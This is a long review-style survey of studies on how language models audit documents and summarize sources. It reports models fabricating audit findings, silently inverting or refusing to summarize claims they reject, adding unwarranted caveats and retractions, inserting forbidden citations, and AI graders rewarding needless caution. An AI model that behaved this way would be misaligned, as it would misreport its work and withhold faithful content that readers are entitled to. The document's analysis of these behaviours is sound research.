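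Another possibility is that the model never read the papers. It received only web addresses and had to fetch each document itself. If fetching failed without a warning, the model had nothing to audit and may have invented findings to fill the table. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish failed retrieval from too much text. They suggest keeping the batch size fixed and comparing web addresses with pasted text. For now, the study is weak evidence about how many documents a model can handle, though it is good evidence that a model can fabricate an audit.

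A program can catch invented details like the squirrel by searching the document for the words the model quotes. This would help less with mismatches, because a model can quote two real sentences and still be wrong about whether they conflict.

In the two smaller tests, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 typos. Parekh and colleagues infer that models miss plausible errors most often. That seems likely, but a difference of three in twelve could easily be due to chance.

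### Flags that are not on the answer key

When Gemini 3.0 Pro read one of the papers on its own, it reported six errors, none of them planted. These may have been false alarms or real errors in the published paper. Parekh and colleagues did not ask an expert, so they could not count the six as false alarms. To support this caution, they cite an earlier study in which, as they describe it, reviewers judged that a large majority of the flags that didn't match a planted error were genuine errors.

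For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 375 test documents, mostly financial and economic reports. GPT-5 found 64% of them. The researchers noticed that many of the other flags pointed to errors in the original documents. They then had GPT-5 read 50 computational linguistics papers and judged 136 of its 196 flags (69%) to be genuine. According to *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), an update from Kensho, the company behind the study, GPT-5.5 finds 76% of the planted inconsistencies.

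"A large majority" fairly describes the result for papers, but not for the financial and general documents, where the graders judged only about half of the flags genuine. The flags were also difficult to judge. Two of the study's authors graded the papers and initially agreed on 68% of the flags, while the financial experts initially agreed on 59%. Each group settled its disagreements by discussion.

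A genuine inconsistency is not always a mismatch, either. Some of the errors in the papers made results look better, but none changed a paper's conclusions, and Lovering and colleagues found no flaw serious enough to mislead a reader. A model that reported all 136 in a summary would be accurate but would distract the reader with trivia.

The same study suggests that natural errors can be harder to find than planted ones. In 25 papers whose authors had later corrected an inconsistency, GPT-5 found 12 of the errors. In 45 financial reports with known errors, mostly in long tables, the best models found only about a tenth. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers with serious real errors. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, as Parekh and colleagues note. These documents differ from those with planted errors, so the comparison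 is rough.

When a model flags errors that nobody planted, almost all of the flags can also be wrong. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) applied several methods to documents that set out how an AI model should behave. One method reported 221 inconsistencies, of which 3 were valid. Two methods that read the whole document reported 25 together, and none were valid. They often flagged a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. A model checking a news article could make the same mistake by flagging a strong claim and overlooking the caveat that follows.

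The share of genuine flags among those that don't match a planted error varies so much that researchers can neither count all such flags as false alarms nor ignore them. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered papers, then used panels of AI models and mathematical software to sort the flags into confirmed, false and ambiguous. For most systems, less than 10% of flags were clearly false. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags on the 15 machine learning papers, and 9 were false. However, no person checked these verdicts, and the panels used models from the same three companies as most of the reviewers.

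Researchers can catch one kind of false alarm without experts by giving the model the original document as well as the altered one. If the model reports the same flaw in the original, where the passage is intact, the report is very probably wrong. Someone who knows the subject still has to check reports of flaws elsewhere in the document.

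## Studies of the summaries that models write

Most people ask a model to summarize a document, not to search it for errors. A summary can mislead by making a claim stronger or broader than the source does, or by repeating a claim that the source's own evidence doesn't support. Studies of model-written summaries mostly measure the first problem.

### Broader claims in summaries of science

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarized 100 full-length clinical articles.

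Two coders read what each text said about its results and looked for three features:

- a generic claim, which describes a whole category without a quantity (the paper's example is "children like sweets", which could mean some, most or all children)
- a claim in the present tense, such as "reduces" where the study found that something "reduced"
- a recommendation to do something

Texts with any of these counted as having a "generalized" conclusion, and the rest as having a "restricted" one. A model overgeneralized if it wrote a generalized summary of a restricted text. A third coder, who didn't know where each text came from, repeated the coding on 100 texts. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

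In the best-known result, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. This range comes from the 100 medical abstracts alone, and each figure is the number of summaries with generalized conclusions minus the number of abstracts that already had them. For example, 20 of the abstracts had generalized conclusions, and 46 of DeepSeek's summaries did when it was given a plain request, so its figure is 26%. The table gives this increase for the newer models under three prompts. A dash marks a prompt that the researchers didn't try.

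| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

A score that subtracts one count from another can hide changes that cancel out. Claude 2, an older model, broadened the conclusions of 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, so its overall score was zero. The newer models rarely narrowed conclusions, so their scores are close to the number they broadened. LLaMA 3.3 could have broadened the conclusions of at most 80 medical abstracts, and it broadened 73 of them under the third prompt.

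The third prompt, which asked for accuracy, roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models that received it (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. As a possible explanation, Peters and Chin-Yee point to the way people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The prompt also never mentioned scope, so it didn't require a model to change "is effective" unless the model classed the phrase as inaccurate. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not the increase.

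The researchers compared the models' summaries with summaries of the same 100 clinical articles that experts had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Only the models' summaries were significantly more general than the articles, and their odds of containing a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times those of the experts' summaries.

The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates how much more likely an outcome is when that outcome is common. If a quarter of the experts' summaries had generalized conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 62% of the models' summaries did, which is about two and a half times as many. The 4.85 is also an average across models, and the paper's regression implies an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for DeepSeek. Claude, which stayed closest to the abstracts, was not in this comparison.

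### Whether a broader claim is an overstatement

The coding treats every broadening alike. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated", a change that would mislead almost nobody. Another reported that a procedure on the veins of patients with severe limb disease was safe and could be performed successfully, but DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", which adds a claim of effectiveness.

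In the online essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Matt Grawitch objects that the study compares models' summaries with abstracts and with expert summaries for clinicians, which are both unusually restrained kinds of writing. Researchers generalize much more freely in their discussion sections, and readers expect some of that interpretation in a summary. Grawitch argues that because the study has no way to separate exaggeration from reasonable inference, it shows only that models depart from the wording of abstracts, which is less than its framing suggests.

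Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not assess whether the generalizations in the original texts were warranted, and that a broad claim can be justified and useful. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the text's claims at their original breadth. That is a reasonable standard for faithfulness, but a summary that broadens a claim doesn't necessarily go beyond the evidence.

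Other parts of the objection are weaker. A model that sees only an abstract has no discussion section to draw on, so any further inference rests on guesswork or on what it learned about the subject in training. Besides using abstracts and expert summaries, the study compared the models' summaries of full articles with the articles themselves and found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the summaries.

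Abstracts are not always restrained either. Generalized conclusions appeared in only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts but in 88 of the 100 from science journals. Grawitch's description therefore fits the medical half of the sample, where the researchers tested all the newer models, but not the science half.

Discussion sections can also be more cautious than abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly each section of papers from eight journals claimed the main result. The discussion made the weakest claim in six of the journals. In the other two, from the humanities and social sciences, the sections made similarly strong claims. The study used one publisher's journals and one model's ratings. It also measured the strength of claims, not their breadth, so a discussion could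 hedge its main result and still apply it to more people.

On balance, Grawitch is right about what the study measured, but the finding isn't just an artifact of the baseline. The experts at *Journal Watch* summarized the same articles without significantly broadening their conclusions, so a medical summary can be useful without doing so. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers might have broadened them more.

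The paper is therefore a mild case of the problem this reference is about. Its abstract warns of generalizations "broader than warranted by the original study", but the evidence shows only that they were broader than the original text. The body of the paper states this limit clearly. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, goes further. It quotes Peters as saying that many of the original articles lacked "problematic generalisations" that then appeared in the summaries, although the researchers had not judged which generalizations were problematic.

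A good two-sentence summary of the paper would report that several models often dropped the limits that texts placed on their findings, and that the researchers did not judge whether the models' broader claims were justified. Dismissing the study as unsound would be a worse error than repeating its abstract, because the large differences between models and between prompts hold whether or not those claims were justified.

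### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the experiment's prompts on one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same generalizations did not reliably appear, but as Grawitch says, this is only an anecdote. The 2025 figures may not apply to AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts evaluating AI generalize from the models tested to AI as a class.

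In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged which sounded more certain, the original or the rewrite. Certainty changed in 30% of GPT-5.4 nano's sentences and 49% of Llama 3.3's, with the other three models in between. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

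Claude 4.5 Haiku changed the certainty of a scientific finding in 48% of cases when it paraphrased the finding, and in 75% when it rewrote the finding for *The New York Times*. It favored phrases such as "scientists have discovered", which remove the original hedge. A summary may itself be based on another summary, so the effect of repeated paraphrasing matters. Claude had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

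These judgments are subjective. Human annotators agreed only weakly about which sentence was more certain. But the judging model matched their average view better than a typical annotator did.

The two studies also produced conflicting results on a simple remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% in their data. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word, which is effectively the same setting, increased distortion. The studies measured different things, so both results may be correct, but a low temperature is not a dependable fix.

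Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if it has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents, taken together, warrant. To measure smoothing, they had one model collect passages that support a claim and another look for passages that qualify or contradict it. A judge model then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. For example, one report said that models based on self-attention are less prone to overfitting (learning quirks of their training data), but the cited evidence showed that such models can be more prone to it when data are scarce.

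The researchers consider a claim materially misleading if the judge scores it 3 or more. On a set of research questions, 27% of claims from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These figures may be too high, because a person who checked a sample agreed with 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

One cause is that the systems seldom read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying mostly on search results. The researchers therefore gave these two models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. The table shows the share of claims scoring 3 or more.

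| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

An instruction that describes the fault may therefore work where a general demand for accuracy does not, especially if the model has the full text, but the models and tasks differ too much from those in the 2025 study to be sure. Smoothing covers only overstatement, so a report that hedged every claim could score well. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since Singha Roy and colleagues describe claims that kept their main point and gained the relevant limits.

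Some results are more favorable to models. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 statements that a model wrote about the contributions of 50 papers. They rated 91.7% of the statements as fully supported by the paper they described and none as unsupported. But a statement can be supported by a paper's claims even if the paper's results are weaker than those claims.

Models may overgeneralize partly because they rate broad statements as credible. In *Generics in science communication*, models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher than laypeople or experts did. A model that rates "parental warmth is protective" as just as credible as a statement about one group of families may not keep the narrower version in its summary.

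### Frames and sentiment in news summaries

Research on news summaries uses "framing" in other senses. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, call a summary framed if it presents events through a recognizable interpretation, for example by choosing loaded words or assigning blame. In one case, a human-written summary states that burgers and sausages in South Africa had contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat, while a model's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Such a frame may fit the evidence, so a framed summary isn't necessarily misleading.

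One study covered 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in framing also labeled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. The often-quoted agreement of 0.61 is the kappa between these expert labels and the three models' majority vote, not between two experts.

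The researchers used the expert labels to correct the vote. Experts considered 77.8% of the summaries that the models had voted framed to be framed, and 16.3% of the rest. If *f* is the share that the models vote framed, the corrected rate is

0.778*f* + 0.163(1 − *f*).

If the models' vote labels half of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is about 47%. The corrected rate always falls between 16.3% and 77.8%, and a 10-point gap between two systems in the vote shrinks to about 6 points after correction. The correction assumes that the vote is equally reliable for every system's summaries.

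Human-written summaries had a corrected rate of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Many of the larger models exceeded both. Models had rates roughly 8 to 19 points lower after further training on these BBC summaries, so they may learn restraint from restrained examples. However, when smaller models had low rates, it was often because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

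The test doesn't label the articles, so it can't show where a frame came from. When a model's summary describes a scandal and the human's doesn't, the model may have added that frame, or it may have kept one from the BBC article that the human writer left out. Either could raise the model's rate above the human baseline.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compares each summary with its source, but only by sentiment. GPT-4o mini labeled news interviews, product reviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a change of framing when a summary's label differed from its source's. This happened in 26.42% of cases, averaged over six models, most of them small.

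Many of these changes are slight. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper with four models, most changes were between neutral and another label, and no model turned positive into negative or the reverse in more than about 4% of summaries.

The label can change even when the summary is good. In one review, a customer praises a tablet's apps and light weight, then complains about its storage and battery and decides to return it. GPT-4o mini labeled the review neutral but labeled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary mentions the good points, the faults and the return, so it is hard to see what it got wrong.

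UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers are "32% more likely to buy a product" after reading a chatbot's summary. Among 70 participants, those who read summaries said they would buy the products in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms. But the researchers had chosen summaries that changed a review's sentiment in extreme ways, such as from negative to positive. The result shows that such changes can sway people, but it does not show that ordinary summaries do.

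### Opinions that turn into statements of fact

Losing track of who made a claim is another way to overstate it. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested this on a task like a reporter's research. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM between 10 and 300 documents, mostly news articles and legal filings, about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked questions ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

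Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites a passage for its claims. With so few answers and a single annotator, this difference could be due to chance, so the types of error are more informative than their frequency.

Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the models described a document's purpose or audience without any basis in the text, or turned an attributed opinion into a general statement. For instance, a model stated a senator's view at a hearing about the dangers of TikTok as fact. Sometimes a model kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but didn't mention who held the view.

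When a summary leaves out who made a claim, readers lose information they need to judge whether the article's evidence supports its framing. If an article's only evidence for an alarming headline is one politician's opinion, a summary that attributes the opinion lets the reader see how weak the support is. Without the attribution, the claim looks like something the article established. A checker that looks only for the claim's words in the source could miss this error, because the article does contain them.

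According to Peters and Chin-Yee, BBC research published in 2025 found misrepresentations in 15% of news summaries from GPT models, 17% from Perplexity, 27% from Microsoft's Copilot and 34% from Gemini. These rates don't show how many of the errors involved lost attribution or missing context.

### Overstatement that the source already contained

The table shows which kinds of overstatement each study can detect.

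| Study | What it compares | Added overstatement | Inherited overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Breadth of the conclusions in summary and source | Yes | No |
| Belem and colleagues | Certainty of the rewritten and original sentences | Yes | No |
| Pastorino and Moosavi | Frames in model-written and human-written summaries | Not separable | Not separable |
| Alessa and colleagues | Sentiment of summary and source | Only if the sentiment changes | No |
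| Hagar and colleagues | Each sentence and the supplied documents | Yes | No |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Each claim and the evidence in the cited documents | Yes, but mixed with inherited | Yes, but mixed with added |

A summary that repeated the breast cancer abstract's "at least as effective" would pass the measures that compare a summary with its source, just as it would pass a faithfulness checker. Only Singha Roy and colleagues' method looks for evidence against the claim, and it would not show whether the model or the abstract had overstated it.

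Some of these measures could penalize a better summary. If the model adds the caveats about the nonsignificant result and the missing margin, the summary will sound less certain than the abstract, and its sentiment may shift from positive to neutral. Belem's measure could count this as distortion and Alessa's as framing bias. Training a model to do well on either measure would therefore discourage it from reporting the mismatch. The measures are still useful because they can also catch a summary that weakens a sound claim without explanation.

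A model can add little overstatement of its own and still repeat the overstatement in its source. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, which recommends Claude for summarizing science, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little to broaden the conclusions it summarized. In Yun and colleagues' experiment, its plain-language summaries of slanted cancer abstracts still carried much of the spin. Some of the abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample may have been overstated too, since 108 of the 200 already had generalized conclusions. Nobody checked how many of those conclusions went beyond their evidence, so the study can't show whether models add more overstatement than they repeat from their sources.

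## Studies of unwarranted doubt and silent correction

A model can also make a claim look weaker than it is. It may add unwarranted doubts, or silently replace a claim it rejects. Researchers have studied these habits less than overstatement. They matter just as much for training, because a model that learns to question weak claims may start to question strong ones.

### Doubts added during revision

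In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models weaken claims when they revise academic writing. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had shaped the originals. Eight GPT versions from OpenAI and four models from other companies revised each paragraph. The prompt gave them only the paragraph and a phrase about where it appeared in the paper, and asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review".

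Another language model then counted the ungrounded qualifications in each revision, meaning sentences that limit or question a claim without support in the material the writer received. Such a sentence may deny that the results establish something, raise a limitation absent from the original, or restrict a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. The counting model also tracked each of the authors' claims. It counted a claim as softened if the revision made it more tentative or confined it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision described the original claim as wrong or unproven.

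The authors' own paragraphs had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5's revisions had 0.05, GPT-5.5's had 0.29 and GPT-6-astra's had 0.94, or roughly one per paragraph. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1.0%. It stood out again when the models wrote new paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results. Every discussion section it wrote contained at least one ungrounded qualification, even though the sheet included the unfavorable results.

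The researchers then varied the request in nine ways. The table shows the share of claims that two of the models softened or retracted under each variation. A dash marks an unpublished figure.

| Request | GPT-6-astra softened | GPT-6-astra retracted | Claude Opus 5.5 softened | Claude Opus 5.5 retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
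| Polish it for a conference submission | 11% | 0.0% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% | 15% | 1.1% |
| Maximize the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% | 14% | 0.6% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% | – | – |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% | – | – |

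GPT-6-astra almost never retracted a claim while polishing. A request for scientific accuracy led to as many retractions as a request to survive peer review, so the prospect of a hostile reader can't be the only trigger. Any request to check the claims seems to be enough. The last request in the table led to about half as many retractions, perhaps because it warns against understatement as well as overstatement. This difference is only suggestive, because each model revised each paragraph once.

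In a further experiment, each model wrote a peer review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph to answer its own criticisms. After one round, GPT-6-astra had retracted 25.3% of the claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3% and GPT-5.5 10.8%, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. One revision replaced a paper's claim that its network "has better stability properties" with a statement that "we therefore do not claim" this.

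Claude altered the text despite its low figure. It too added qualifications, and after three rounds 24% of the authors' claims were missing from its paragraphs, compared with 27% to 30% for the GPT versions. It also inserted references to work published after the paper, although the instructions forbade new citations.

### Whether the doubts were justified

A retraction may be a good correction, and a model that sees only one paragraph can't know what the rest of the paper shows. Two PhD students therefore read the full papers and judged 58 claims from revisions that GPT-6-astra wrote when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The tracking model had marked 46 of these claims as retracted. The researchers included the other 12 so that the students couldn't assume every claim had been marked that way.

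Both students found that the revision had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, but reached no such agreement on the other 10. They judged all 20 changes to claims they both considered overstated or contradicted to be warranted, and all four changes to claims they both considered supported to be unnecessary. The hard cases were explanations of why a result occurred, which the papers' data often neither confirmed nor refuted. Of 15 changes to such explanations, the students agreed that six were warranted and four were not.

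One unnecessary change concerned a paper on plain-language summaries of research. The paper concludes that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more than others, and its readability scores confirm this. GPT-6-astra had not seen the scores and wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". A model that reads only an abstract could make the same mistake.

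The students also found fewer retractions than the tracking model did. Of the 58 claims, 18 were retracted according to both students and 28 according to at least one. The published retraction rates, including the 7.9% and 25.3%, may therefore be about twice what careful readers would report. The difference between models is more reliable, because two other tracking models also found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's revisions.

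The added qualifications were less useful than the retractions. The students judged 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification is accurate but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already hedged the claim. Most of these doubts therefore add clutter rather than errors. Clutter would do more harm in a two-sentence summary, where a redundant caveat can take the place of a finding.

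### AI reviewers that reward caution

Liao and colleagues also tested how AI reviewers respond to this style by having Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score revised paragraphs from 1 to 10. The two models gave GPT-6-astra's revisions 1.22 points more overall when it had addressed a reviewer's likely concerns than when it had only polished the text.

Those two versions differ in many ways, so the researchers tested the qualifications separately. Another model, Grok 4.7, deleted only the qualifying words from 144 revisions. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points (95% interval 0.70 to 0.95), and the score for soundness fell by 1.12. The reviewers complained that claims were too broad or that the paragraph didn't discuss limitations.

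Some of this fall may be justified, because about a quarter of the qualifications the students checked were warranted, and a reviewer should notice when a needed caveat is missing. The deletions also shortened the paragraphs by about a fifth, and scores fell further when more words were removed. But even in the third of cases with the smallest cuts, the overall score dropped by 0.41 points. A cleaner test would delete only the qualifications that people judged redundant.

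This matters because developers often train models on scores from other models. If a grader rewards caveats whether or not they are needed, training will teach the model to add them to everything, including summaries of sound research. Asking the grader to watch for excessive caution may not be enough. Even when the reviewers criticized a GPT revision as too cautious, they gave it between 6.50 and 6.79 on average, compared with 5.72 to 5.81 for the polished versions. Liao and colleagues advise against using such scores to select revisions or train models unless someone checks the qualifications against the evidence. They could not tell what in OpenAI's training had produced the habit, so blaming AI graders for it would be speculation.

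Graders can also see overstatement where there is none. In the same study, a language model judged whether each paper's evidence supported the authors' claims. Two other PhD students used the same evidence to review 12 claims the model had labeled overstated or contradicted, and they did not both agree with the label on any of them. Both agreed with the label on 9 of the 12 claims it had labeled supported.

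Human readers found the cautious style harder to read. Four PhD students rated GPT-6-astra's polished paragraphs and its reviewer-proofed ones without knowing which were which. Ease of reading fell from 5.75 for the polished paragraphs to 5.05 for the reviewer-proofed ones on a seven-point scale, and the authors' apparent certainty fell from 4.35 to 3.38 on a five-point scale. Four readers are too few to generalize from, but their ratings show that a high score from an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily mean a clearer text.

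### Summaries that change claims the model rejects

An unannounced change is much harder to notice in a summary than in a revision, because authors can compare a revision with their own draft, while people who read a summary usually haven't read the source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how often models make such changes when a document contradicts what they learned in training.

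The researchers built 940 pairs of short documents, each written like an institutional report on a large study. The two documents in a pair use the same template, but one reports a claim that models accept and the other a claim that they reject. The topics include health, stereotypes, mathematics and contested political questions. The main task was to summarize a document in one sentence. The researchers sorted the responses into eight categories, which the table illustrates with a document that makes the dangerous claim that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs.

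| Category | What a summary might say | Counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs | Yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same, with a separate note that this contradicts medical advice | Yes |
| Hedging | A study "claims" or "suggests" this | No |
| Editorial label | A study "falsely" claimed this | No |
| Appended correction | The claim, then "however, infants should sleep on their backs" | No |
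| Reframing | A fictional or satirical study found this | No |
| Refusal | No summary | No |
| Silent inversion | A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs | No |

The main score is the share of faithful summaries for documents the model agrees with, minus the share for documents it disagrees with. This gap was positive for every model tested, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and faithfully summarized 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with. On contested political, moral and scientific questions the gap was close to zero, so models seem to override a source only when they are confident it is wrong.

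The title and abstract describe these changes as silent, which fits some models better than others. On health misinformation, false science and stereotypes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the disagreeable documents, which is unhelpful but visible to the user, and silently inverted only 1.3%. The open model Tulu-3 70B, at one stage of its training, inverted 46.9% of the same documents.

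The scoring instructions also count phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging, and hedging as a failure, even though a summarizer is often right to attribute a doubtful claim to its source. An appended correction differs little from a transparent disclaimer, since both tell the reader what the document reports and that the model disagrees. The gap therefore measures how differently a model treats claims it believes and claims it rejects, but not how often it deceives the reader.

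Inversions were very rare in real text. When seven models summarized 328 social media posts containing health misinformation, only two of 4,592 responses contained silent inversions. When the models answered directly, between 37.2% and 45.7% of their summaries still counted as unfaithful, mostly because of hedging. The posts made their claims less forcefully than the invented reports, which may have made the models less likely to reverse them.

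Asking for written reasoning before the summary often made the summaries less faithful. With this request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported only 10.3% of the documents whose claims it disagreed with and 42.4% of those whose claims it accepted. It often treated a document as a parody or a thought experiment. That suspicion was partly correct, because the researchers had invented the studies. But dismissing accurate claims as fiction is a false alarm, and a test with only false claims would have missed it.

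### How training changes the response

Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 are open models whose developers released versions from successive stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. During DPO, the gap rose from 6.3 to 26.1 points for the small Tulu-3 model, from 4.2 to 31.2 for the large one and from 5.0 to 11.3 for OLMo-3 7B. A final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, did not remove it.

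The kind of failure also changed. On the safety-related topics, the large Tulu-3 model's faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3% during DPO, while its silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9% and hedging barely changed. Preference training therefore made the model's disagreement more common and harder to see.

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. The evidence for this is mixed. A model trained to predict the preferred answer still favored faithful summaries in 78.6% of the safety-related pairs, compared with 97.4% of pairs on contested questions. When the researchers trained their own models without safety data, faithfulness on the safety-related topics improved by 7.5 points after DPO, but the overall gap only shrank from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so safety data can explain only part of the problem. Marking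 faithful summaries as the better answers had a larger effect, reducing the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

Instructions are a less dependable remedy. The researchers told 15 models to report only what the document states and to add no judgment. The share of faithful summaries rose by a median of 8.8 points, but it fell for five models. Without this instruction, Gemma-3 12B often reported a stereotype accurately and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction banned disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on documents with stereotypes dropped by 26.3 points. A developer who wants faithful summaries should therefore make clear that a separate note of disagreement is allowed.

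### When silent correction misleads

Zahraei and colleagues separate requests to report a source from requests for advice. If a parent asks how a baby should sleep, the model should answer "on its back", even if the document recommends another position. That answer would be false if the parent had asked what the document recommends.

There is still a case for silent correction. A tired parent may act on the first line of a summary and skip the disclaimer, and a summary that quietly reverses dangerous advice protects them. Repeating a false claim, even to reject it, may also make it more familiar. For small slips, the reader gains nothing from disclosure. If a report gives a total as 1,250 in a table and 1,520 in one sentence, and the table's rows add up to 1,250, a summary can use 1,250 without comment.

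But silent correction makes a bad source look reliable. The parent who reads that the document recommends sleeping on the back has no reason to distrust its next piece of advice, or to avoid opening it. A health official who uses a model to screen leaflets for dangerous advice would approve this one. A doctor needs a patient's symptoms as the patient reported them, even if they seem implausible, because the odd detail may be the important one.

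Readers also can't check a correction they don't know about, and some corrections are wrong, as GPT-6-astra's was with the *eLife* paper. An open warning protects the parent just as well if it comes early enough to be noticed, and putting it first addresses most of the worry about hurried readers. Silent correction is therefore hard to defend except for obvious slips that don't affect the conclusion.

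Hedging is a subtler case. "The study claims" is a fair way to report a finding if the model uses it for every study. But if the model writes "found" for results it believes and "claims" for those it doubts, it passes judgment without giving a reason. When the doubt comes from the source's own evidence, the model can easily give the reason. For example, a summary of the fulvestrant abstract can mention the missing margin, which the reader can check against the abstract. When the doubt comes from the model's own knowledge, the summary should say so, since the reader won't find the reason in the source.

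### Distrust of entertainment news

Doubt can also depend on a text's subject. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models only the text of genuine articles from a collection of mostly celebrity stories and asked whether each article was real or fake. The table shows how often they called a genuine article fake.

| Model | Entertainment (1,421 articles) | Hard news (379 articles) |
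|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
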